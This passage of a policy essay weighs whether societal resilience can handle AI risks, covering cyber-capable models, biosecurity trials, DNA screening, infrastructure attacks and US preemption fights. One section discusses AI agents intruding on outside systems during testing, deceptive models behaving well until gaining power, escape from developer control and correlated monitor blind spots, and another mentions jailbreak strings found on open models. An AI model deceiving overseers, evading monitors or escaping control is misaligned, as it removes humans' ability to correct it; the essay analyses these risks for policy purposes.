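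More than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates, nearly all of them marked as such after early September. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. This helps defenders if the other finder gets the flaw fixed, but hurts them if that finder is an attacker.

VulnCheck also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, and it doubts that the rest are of much use to them. But the project looks for flaws early so that they can be fixed before anyone exploits them, so a low number could also mean that it is working. The exploitation figures don't show which explanation is right, and they leave out flaws that are still secret.

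A fix protects people only once they install it. Anthropic counts fixes that maintainers have released, but warns that users may not have installed them widely. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make this comparison faster and cheaper, which makes slow installation more dangerous.

### How long the head start lasted

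Anthropic kept models of this strength from the public for nine weeks. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, as far as the company knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it now considered sufficient. The power, water and healthcare organisations invited in June therefore had almost no time with such a model before the public got a restricted version.

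The safeguards extended the head start in a weaker form, since ordinary users could use the model but not, in theory, its most dangerous skills. How soon an unrestricted equivalent becomes available depends on open models. If open models had trailed Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that AISI measured, one would have matched it between August and November 2026. The July results for Kimi K3 suggest that this gap could be longer. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards.

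Glasswing also shows how hard it is to reach enough defenders while keeping a model restricted. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need advanced tools. In June it had about 200 partners, at most about 0.2% of that number. These partners were well chosen, because a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation can protect millions of computers. But a software company cannot install the repair for a hospital that has switched off updates for fear of breaking a scanner.

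### Staged access for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently. On 3 September it released the model to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and planned to loosen the restrictions for more defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

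Anthropic at first withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI released Astra but withheld some of its abilities. OpenAI's approach lets the public use Astra for everything else, and defenders keep their advantage after the public release, but only as long as the safeguards hold. When only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview, an outsider had to steal it or find a dishonest insider, whereas anyone with a subscription to Astra can look for a way past its restrictions.

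Anthropic has since adopted a similar system. From 6 October, security teams could apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models, CNA reports. The lowest level covers work such as analysing malicious software. The next adds authorised test attacks and is open only to organisations. The highest has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of this group.

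Defenders may also soon have to strengthen their networks again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into a much better protected simulated network than the one Mythos Preview broke into in April. If open models followed Astra by four to seven months, a model with that ability would become available for anyone to download between January and April 2027. An organisation that spent the summer fixing the kind of basic weaknesses Mythos Preview exploited might still be vulnerable to it.

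### Which defences fit inside the buffer?

The table compares several defences with a buffer of four to seven months. AISI measured that range only for hacking, so it is a rough guide for biological threats.

| Defence | Time it has taken | Inside four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| A company repairs its own software | Often days or weeks | Yes |
| Volunteers repair open-source software | 12% of reported flaws fixed by November | Urgent cases only |
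| A power company installs a repair | Up to 70 days, or longer with a written plan | Usually |
| Hospitals install a repair | More than two months for many | Most, but not all |
| Scientists develop a vaccine | About 11 months for Covid-19 | No |
| A government introduces DNA screening rules | 18 months from order to planned start | No |

The power company figure comes from the security standards for important systems on the North American grid. Operators must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They then have another 35 days to install a patch or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. A plan may be the sensible choice, because installing a patch can mean restarting a control system and interrupting supply, but the plan can leave the flaw in place for much longer.

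Hospitals that were slow to fix a serious Windows flaw in 2017 were left exposed to attack. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March. On 12 May, 59 days later, a worm called WannaCry used the flaw to spread around the world, disrupting about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. The rest escaped, some because they had installed the patch and some through luck. Protecting most hospitals in time is a real success against an ordinary cyberattack, though it doesn't help patients at the others.

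Vaccines fail the test for a different reason, which is that scientists can't use the buffer to develop one without knowing which pathogen to target. British regulators authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That was unusually fast, and most of the world waited much longer for doses. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of 100 days, which would fit inside the buffer, but a warning that models can help make pathogens doesn't identify the one someone will choose.

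The buffer is still long enough for some preparation. Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring and building factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. She also wants drugs and vaccines that work against many related viruses. A government could buy masks within a few months if it had the money ready. The factories and broad vaccines would take years, so work on them has to begin long before any particular model causes alarm.

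Rules are slow to take effect because officials have to write them, consult the affected companies and give those companies time to comply. President Biden ordered new standards for screening DNA orders in October 2023, and they were due to become binding on federally funded buyers in April 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration ordered a replacement.

### When the buffer is too short

Toner acknowledges that her strategy could fail because the buffer is too short or the defences are too hard to build. She also worries that someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. There would then be no buffer, because attackers would already have the models. She limits her argument to people misusing AI and is much less confident that societies could adapt to systems that escape human control.

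She is most pessimistic about a future in which AI improves so fast that several dangers arrive within a few years. The number of defences that a country has to build at once depends on how long each takes and how often a new danger appears:

defences under way = time per defence ÷ time between new dangers

If each defence takes a year and a new danger appears every four months, defenders will be working on three defences at any time. A large bank could hire a team for each, but in a small town the same two people might have to secure the water plant, restore the hospital's backups and test the emergency radios.

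## Which catastrophic risks does resilience leave uncovered?

Resilience protects poorly against a danger when one or more of these conditions hold:

- The first event does irreversible damage, so defenders can't recover and do better next time.
- An attack costs much less than the defence against it.
- The defence takes longer to build than the adaptation buffer lasts.
- The danger comes from a developer's own system, which can do harm before anyone else has the capability.
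- The people who could build the defence would gain too little from it to pay for it.

Irreversible damage is the most serious of these because resilience depends partly on learning from experience. Suppose that the first of ten cyberattacks does $1 billion of damage, and that each attack teaches defenders enough to halve the damage from the next. The total is:

$1 billion × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) ≈ $2 billion

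Without learning, the total loss would be $10 billion, but no amount of learning reduces the $1 billion lost in the first event. If that event were a pandemic that killed ten million people, only defences already in place could have lowered the death toll. In their paper on adaptation, Bernardi and colleagues similarly warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond, and that this matters most when the damage is permanent.

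### An engineered pandemic

An engineered pandemic meets at least three of the conditions. Nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. Developing a vaccine takes longer than the four to seven months the buffer may last. And companies have little reason to develop one against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet.

Defences that work against many diseases can still make a large difference. Suppose health officials detect an outbreak at 100 cases, and cases double every four days. After 100 days, the target time for developing a new vaccine, unchecked doubling would produce 100 × 2^25 cases, or about 3.4 billion. If masks, ventilation and testing stretched the doubling time to ten days, there would be 100 × 2^10 cases, or about 100,000. A real outbreak would slow as people became immune or stayed at home, so the first figure is too high. The example still shows how much these measures could slow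 the spread while a vaccine is developed, provided governments have the masks and tests ready.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect existing defences against bioterrorism, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, to work just as well when the terrorist uses AI. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already widely available online. Their argument is persuasive if the main obstacles are materials and hands-on skill. Adler, who has led tests of this danger at OpenAI, accepts that materials may be a bigger obstacle than people think, but he is not comfortable relying on that.

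### What the laboratory trial found

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a summer 2025 experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on safe tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

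Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

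The trial was less informative than planned because so few people succeeded. The researchers had designed it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

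The trial also shows that written tests can be poor predictors of laboratory performance. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites another study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that someone planning an attack would need know-how that is hard to get from text.

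The participants also had advantages that a terrorist might lack. They did not have to set up a laboratory or buy materials, and they attempted separate tasks rather than one complete project. A novice starting from nothing would probably have done worse.

But the models have improved a great deal since 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer evidence comes mostly from written exercises. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial of how well novices could plan an attack with help from the company's new model. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection wrote that its laboratory trials of more capable models were at an early stage.

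Automation could also make hands-on skill less important. In Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues' *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, an older OpenAI model programmed a laboratory robot well enough for it to complete a routine job in three experiments. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI may eventually automate more laboratory work. Someone would still need access to an automated laboratory, so the companies that run these laboratories could also check their customers.

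In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the lab. They may have expected the risk to rise less than skill because an attacker also needs materials and a wish to kill. These are personal judgements, but they suggest that even a large gain in skill would not remove the other obstacles.

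### Attackers who already have a laboratory

Lack of skill and equipment is much less of an obstacle for a well-funded group. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It treated the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but concluded that it did not cross Anthropic's threshold for helping to create novel ones. Anthropic said this second conclusion was much less clear than for previous models.

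Anthropic's threshold matters for resilience because many defences work only against known threats. A government can stockpile a vaccine against smallpox, but not against a pathogen that nobody has seen.

People with some training may also gain more from AI than novices do. According to the review, they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers better, while specialists gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. GovAI adds that AI agents let experts try many more designs than before.

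Few groups have both the means and the desire to cause a pandemic, and a government that tried it would endanger its own population. Yet a small number of capable groups can be as dangerous as a much larger number of novices. If ten groups each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 9.6%

A hundred novices with a 0.1% chance each would produce almost the same risk. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a reassuring trial of novices provides only part of the evidence needed to judge the risk.

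### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order custom synthetic DNA from companies. In gene-synthesis screening, the company compares the order with a list of dangerous sequences and checks the customer before deciding whether to fill the order. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening, and so do many people who are far more worried about AI. In June 2026, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed an open letter asking the United States to require screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

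Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, but others do not. If nine in ten suppliers screened perfectly, they would stop 90% of dangerous orders if attackers chose suppliers at random, but attackers have good reason to look for a supplier that doesn't screen. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, so American rules alone would leave a large gap.

The United States introduced a stronger policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that NIST has tested. The policy also requires machines that make DNA inside a laboratory to refuse any job that approved software has not authorised.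 A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after President Trump ordered a replacement for the earlier rules. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both these buyers and those the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, but suppliers that sell only to private buyers have little reason to pay for screening.

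Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Neither had passed by mid-November, and NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants the next Congress to pass a combined version. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could also spread through trade, because foreign suppliers would have to screen in order to sell in America. Suppliers with no American customers would not face this pressure.

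Even universal screening would stop only the orders it recognised as dangerous. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. After updates, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Liu and colleagues later found that every AI agent they tested outperformed the median expert at three tasks, including getting past screening. Their result doesn't show how often a real supplier would fill such an order, but it suggests that screeners can't rely on attackers lacking expertise.

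AI can also help screeners judge what a sequence does, not only what it resembles. US rules were due to require this sort of screening from 13 October. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not published the guidance suppliers needed. The November policy has since replaced those rules and made NIST responsible for setting standards and testing whether screeners can be fooled. That should make screening more reliable, if NIST gets the money.

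### An attack on infrastructure

Power grids and water systems are much better suited to resilience, because people can usually repair them. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers restored it within about six hours, partly by going to substations and operating the equipment by hand. They did not need to know who the hackers were or what software they had used.

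The main difficulty is the cost of protecting every possible target. In AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, a typical successful break-in cost $168, so an attacker could try 100 networks for about $17,000. If protecting each of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States cost $20,000, the total would be $1 billion. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because AISI tested the model without its safeguards on a network with no security team. An attacker who broke into a water company's computers would also need to take further steps to cut off its water.

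AI makes defence cheaper too, but some small operators run equipment so old that nobody makes updates for it. They may do better to invest in a way to switch to manual control than in trying to keep every attacker out.

Recovery also becomes much harder when many places need help at once. After a storm, American power companies send repair crews to one another, which works because a storm rarely hits the whole country. A flaw in widely used software could affect every region on the same day. Suppose a country has enough specialists to restore ten utilities at a time, and each takes three days. Restoring a hundred would take a month. Hospitals with a few days of backup power could manage a three-day outage but not a month-long one.

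If an attack damages a large transformer, replacing it can take more than a year, so a grid without spares might stay weak long after engineers have removed the attacker. More spares and trained crews would help with recovery from both attacks and storms. Resilience can therefore cover most attacks on infrastructure, but a simultaneous attack on many operators could still kill people before help reached them.

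### An AI system that escapes its developer's control

Kapoor and Narayanan also see resilience as the main defence against misaligned AI, which acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In their 2025 essay, they wrote that defences against misuse "will also serve as protection against potential misalignment risks". For example, an AI agent that tries to break into a bank faces the same security as a human thief.

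Kapoor and Narayanan give two other reasons for confidence. Organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones, and a system that misunderstands instructions will fail those earlier tasks. A system could behave well only until it gained power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for signs of deception.

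Toner doubts that adaptation would help much against a system that escapes human control. She points out that societies have long experience with criminals gaining dangerous tools from new technologies, but no experience with machines more capable than people. There may also be no adaptation buffer when the danger comes from a developer's own system, because the first model with a dangerous capability could itself cause the harm.

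The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Agents under test reached other organisations' computers before any customer had chosen to trust them, so gradual adoption did not prevent the intrusions. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems, and stopping it did not require a new kind of defence. Ordinary security evidently offers some protection against agents with the abilities of 2026.

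It is much less clear that ordinary security would work against a system far better at hacking than the people and software defending a network. Outside defenders may have only the previous generation of models while the developer alone has the newest one. The developer could use AI to watch its own systems, but extra monitors add little protection if they share a weakness. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three had the same blind spot, they could still miss 10%.

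Bernardi and colleagues describe a slower loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better, until people can no longer supervise those decisions. This danger grows with adoption, so society has time to respond. Governments could restrict automation in some high-stakes roles, require human approval for important decisions, and protect staff who report problems. As a last resort, they could remove a harmful AI system from its role, much as competition authorities break up a company that abuses its power.

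That last remedy works only while people can still remove the system. Governments might be unable to remove a system that had escaped and copied itself to computers around the world. Better security at banks and power companies could limit the harm it did, but would not bring it back under control. The developer has the best chance to prevent this kind of catastrophe, before the system escapes.

### Who will pay for resilience?

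Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience, the strategy they recommend. In their 2025 essay, they cite the long-standing complaint that governments are "massively underinvesting" in areas such as pandemic prevention. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They wrote that they had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support, such as independent audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They blame an American political system in which too many people can block a decision and procedures have multiplied.

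Private organisations also have too little reason to fill the gap. Suppose that a water company has a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost the company $2 million and its community $50 million in total. A defence that costs $50,000 a year would halve that chance. The expected saving is:

- for the company: 0.5 × 1% × $2 million = $10,000 a year
- for the whole community: 0.5 × 1% × $50 million = $250,000 a year

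The defence is worth five times what it costs, but the company would lose $40,000 a year by buying it. A subsidy or a legal requirement could fix this. Countries face the same problem with pandemic defences, because a government that detects an outbreak early also protects people abroad who didn't help pay for the detection.

Kapoor and Narayanan hope that fear of AI will make governments act on dangers they have long neglected. But they oppose relabelling those dangers as AI risks, because money might then go to measures that deal only with AI.

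They also warn that if governments don't invest in resilience, they may impose more burdensome and less effective restrictions later. This is a good reason to start now, but it also weakens the case for relying on resilience alone. A country's protection next year will depend on the masks it has bought, the crews it has trained and the suppliers it has required to screen their orders. The new American screening policy will not be in full force until October.

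## Do measures against one kind of risk make the other worse?

Keeping powerful AI models in few hands limits how many people could use them for an attack. It also leaves more of society relying on the same few models, so a measure against capability-triggered risk can increase the harm from ordinary use.

### Shared flaws

Licences and audits cost small developers proportionally more than large ones, and limits on open-weight models would remove some of the cheapest alternatives to the big companies' products. Kapoor and Narayanan worry that these measures would push customers towards the same suppliers.

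Suppose a hundred hospitals use AI to decide which patients need care first, and each model has a 1% chance a year of developing a serious fault. If all the hospitals use one model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail together. If ten unrelated models serve ten hospitals each, the chance that at least one group fails rises to 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10), but a failure of all hundred becomes almost impossible. Both cases average one failed hospital a year. The single model is still more dangerous, because ten failing hospitals can send patients to the other ninety.

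Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying operations.

The AI market is already concentrated. In December 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Competition authorities measure concentration by adding up the squares of the market shares:

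40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Menlo has invested heavily in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. The United States had no licensing law for AI models then, so licensing can't have caused this concentration, though it might reinforce it.

More suppliers might help less than the hospital example suggests. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes made by more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models tended to make similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

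### Open release

Open-weight models give customers more choice and let outsiders study a model without its developer's permission. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of characters that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. The research exposed a flaw common to several companies' models, but it also showed attackers how to use an open model to prepare an attack on a closed one.

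The clearest evidence of harm from open models concerns images. In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. It judged nearly 3,000 of them to be illegal child sexual abuse material. Offenders could download the tools they needed and work offline, where no company could filter what they made. The developer of Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, had removed much of the sexual material from the training data for the second version, but people could keep using the first.

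There is much less evidence on weapons. In 2024, Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the danger they add beyond closed models and existing tools such as search engines. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured this. That year, the US Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor open models rather than restrict them. Both assessments predate the AI models of 2026, which are much better at hacking.

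Attackers use closed models too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations. But Anthropic could at least ban their accounts.

A developer that delays an open release can still publish later, but it can't take back a release that proves dangerous. This is a good argument for testing the strongest open models with their safeguards removed before they are released. It doesn't justify restricting the many open models that are far too weak to help with a serious attack.

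### Federal rules in exchange for state laws

In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest frontier developers to hire licensed outside auditors to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. In return, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

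The draft left in place state laws on the use of AI and general laws such as those on civil rights and product liability. But the line between development and use is hard to draw. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in practice regulated slaughterhouses. By the same logic, if a company could obey a chatbot law only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the law regulates development.

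The table shows which everyday protections were at stake. The sponsors' list comes from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

| State protection | What it covers | Effect of the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Public summaries of training data | Overridden, according to the sponsors |
| California SB 942 | Watermarks on AI-made images, audio and video | Partly overridden, according to the sponsors |
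| Texas TRAIGA | Developing AI intended to make child abuse material or illegal deepfakes, among other things | Almost certainly overridden, according to Bullock |
| Colorado SB 189 | A lighter replacement for the state's law on algorithmic bias | Almost certainly overridden, according to Bullock |
| California privacy rules | Automated decisions about people | Some almost certainly overridden, according to Bullock |
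| Child-safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's | Duties on companies that operate chatbots | Uncertain, according to Bullock |

In *US Federal*, DLA Piper interprets the draft as leaving laws on companion chatbots in place. California's SB 243 would probably have stayed in force, because a company can add a break reminder or a crisis referral without retraining its model.

The draft would also have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal versions. Trahan's office described those laws as "federalized", but Roll Call pointed out that the draft did not distinguish federalizing them from overriding them.

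Opposition came from both parties. A letter against the freeze drew signatures from 203 legislators in 42 states (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). More than 130 organisations asked Congress to set minimum standards that states could exceed (Consumer Federation of America, *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial*, 2026). The Republican congressman Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter", and leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). NetChoice, which represents technology companies, objected instead to the audits, out of concern for developers' trade secrets.

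The sponsors answered that the freeze would end after three years and that state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. In July they introduced a bill with a narrower override, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves laws that protect minors. In a statement published by Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, who had backed the June draft, called the new bill "targeted" and preferable to a "fifty-state patchwork".

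A Utah bill would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, and also child protection plans if minors were likely to use their popular chatbots. It died after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, Utah could still require the child protection plans but not the frontier safety plans.

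CNA reports that Anthropic's draft bill would override certain state laws, such as those in force in California. SB 53 is the most obvious candidate, because it covers much of the same ground as the draft. The reported terms do not identify any everyday protection that would be lost. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so its position is consistent if its bill counts as strong.

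None of these overrides has become law. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass it first. Trahan's planned rewrite after the midterms would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which is close to what the 130 organisations wanted. Courts might struggle to apply that test to a state law that is stricter in one way and weaker in another, such as one that requires reports within 24 hours but for fewer kinds of incident than the federal law.

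At a panel on 1 December, a state legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate discussed the prospects for a federal law. None predicted a comprehensive one within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

This conflict is political rather than technical. An audit of pathogen risks works just as well in a state that regulates chatbots, and Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) argued that Congress could pass the draft's worthwhile parts on their own. But some legislators may vote for audits only if companies get a single set of national rules in return.

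The trade group CCIA predicts that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. This is industry's main estimate of the value of a single rulebook. Broadband Breakfast reports that $561 billion of this would be tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. Faster adoption would also expose more people to AI's failures, so a full estimate would have to subtract the harm the state laws would have prevented.

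### Limited staff and money

A regulator's experts can't test a model for weapons knowledge and inspect a hiring tool at the same time. There are few figures on how any one authority divides its staff between the two kinds of work, but budgets and enforcement records give some indication.

CAISI, the US government's main AI tester, has an annual appropriation of about $15 million, according to Trahan's office. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for work that mostly concerns frontier models. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements, so even a well-funded CAISI might not have enforced the rules vigorously.

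Enforcement of rules on AI use can be weak even when it doesn't compete with frontier-model oversight for funding. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller examined how New York City enforced its law on automated hiring tools. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

In Europe, the Commission can already enforce the rules for general-purpose models, but the rules for high-risk uses have been delayed, so someone with a complaint about a biased hiring tool cannot yet rely on them. The delay is not evidence that work on frontier models took staff away from enforcing the rules on uses, since national authorities do most of that enforcement.

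Making developers pay for outside audits would save public money but give auditors a reason to please the companies that hire them, a problem Bullock sees in the Illinois law. Officials could license auditors and check their work, but that would require some of the staff the audits were meant to save.

### Measures with something for both sides

Policies such as transparency, incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers help against both kinds of risk, though each has drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan support all of them, as do many people who expect AI to become far more dangerous than they do.

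Transparency rules can produce paperwork that contains little information. Bullock thinks xAI meets California's requirements with a minimal framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. More detailed reports could reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so the FRONTIER Act allows redactions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Someone then has to check that companies don't also redact facts that are merely embarrassing.

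Incident reporting also creates work for officials and legal risk for companies. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite would still expand this reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

Whistleblower protection may be the cheapest of these measures, but the risks it covers depend on its wording. The June draft protected only employees who reported a violation of federal law. A company could train a model that helps with pathogens without breaking any law, so an engineer who warned the government about it might have had no protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover reports to the authorities about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That could include a chatbot that encourages teenagers to harm themselves as well as a model that helps with weapons.

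Outside researchers face a different obstacle, because a company can suspend their accounts for trying to make its model misbehave. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to suspend or sue people who test their models in good faith. This would let more people study closed models, which would reduce one drawback of keeping them closed. But an attacker looking for a jailbreak can send the same prompts as a researcher, so companies would have to vet applicants for this protection without rejecting their critics.

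Even at their best, these measures mostly produce information. If a report shows that a model is dangerous, someone still has to decide whether to restrict it.

### Robustness or expected value?

Kapoor and Narayanan would make such decisions by robustness, their test that a policy should do no harm even if the assumptions behind it are wrong. The usual alternative is expected value, which weighs each possible result by its probability. The two methods lead to the same decision about hospital backups but can lead to different decisions about restrictions.

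Consider a proposal to delay the release of a powerful open-weight model by a year. The delay would cost $2 billion in lost research and competition. If the model would give attackers a real advantage, the extra year for defenders would prevent $500 billion of harm. If it wouldn't, the delay would prevent nothing. With p as the chance that the advantage is real, the delay has a positive expected value when:

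p × $500 billion > $2 billion

This is true for any p above 0.4%. An official who put the chance at 10% would expect a net gain of $48 billion. The delay would still fail the robustness test, because it would do more harm than good if the danger weren't real.

Suppose the government could instead spend $2 billion on hospital backups that would save $5 billion in ordinary blackouts. The robustness test favours the backups because they gain $3 billion whatever the truth about the model. But if the government had the money or political support for only one of the two, the official who accepted the 10% figure would choose the delay.

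Kapoor and Narayanan have good reason to distrust that choice, because forecasters disagree widely. If the chance were 0.04%, the expected gain would become an expected loss of $1.8 billion. A large enough imagined catastrophe could justify almost any restriction. A government that accepted ten such delays on weak evidence would impose $20 billion of costs.

But their test treats doing nothing as the safe starting point. If the model is dangerous, a government that chose only the backups would still lose $500 billion, or $497 billion after counting the backups' benefit. The delay would lose at most $2 billion. Someone who wanted to avoid the worst outcome under either view would therefore choose the delay, even without an estimate of p.

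A shorter delay might satisfy more people. At the same rate, a three-month delay would cost $500 million, and testers could use the time to look for evidence that the danger was real. If they found none, the developer could then publish the weights.
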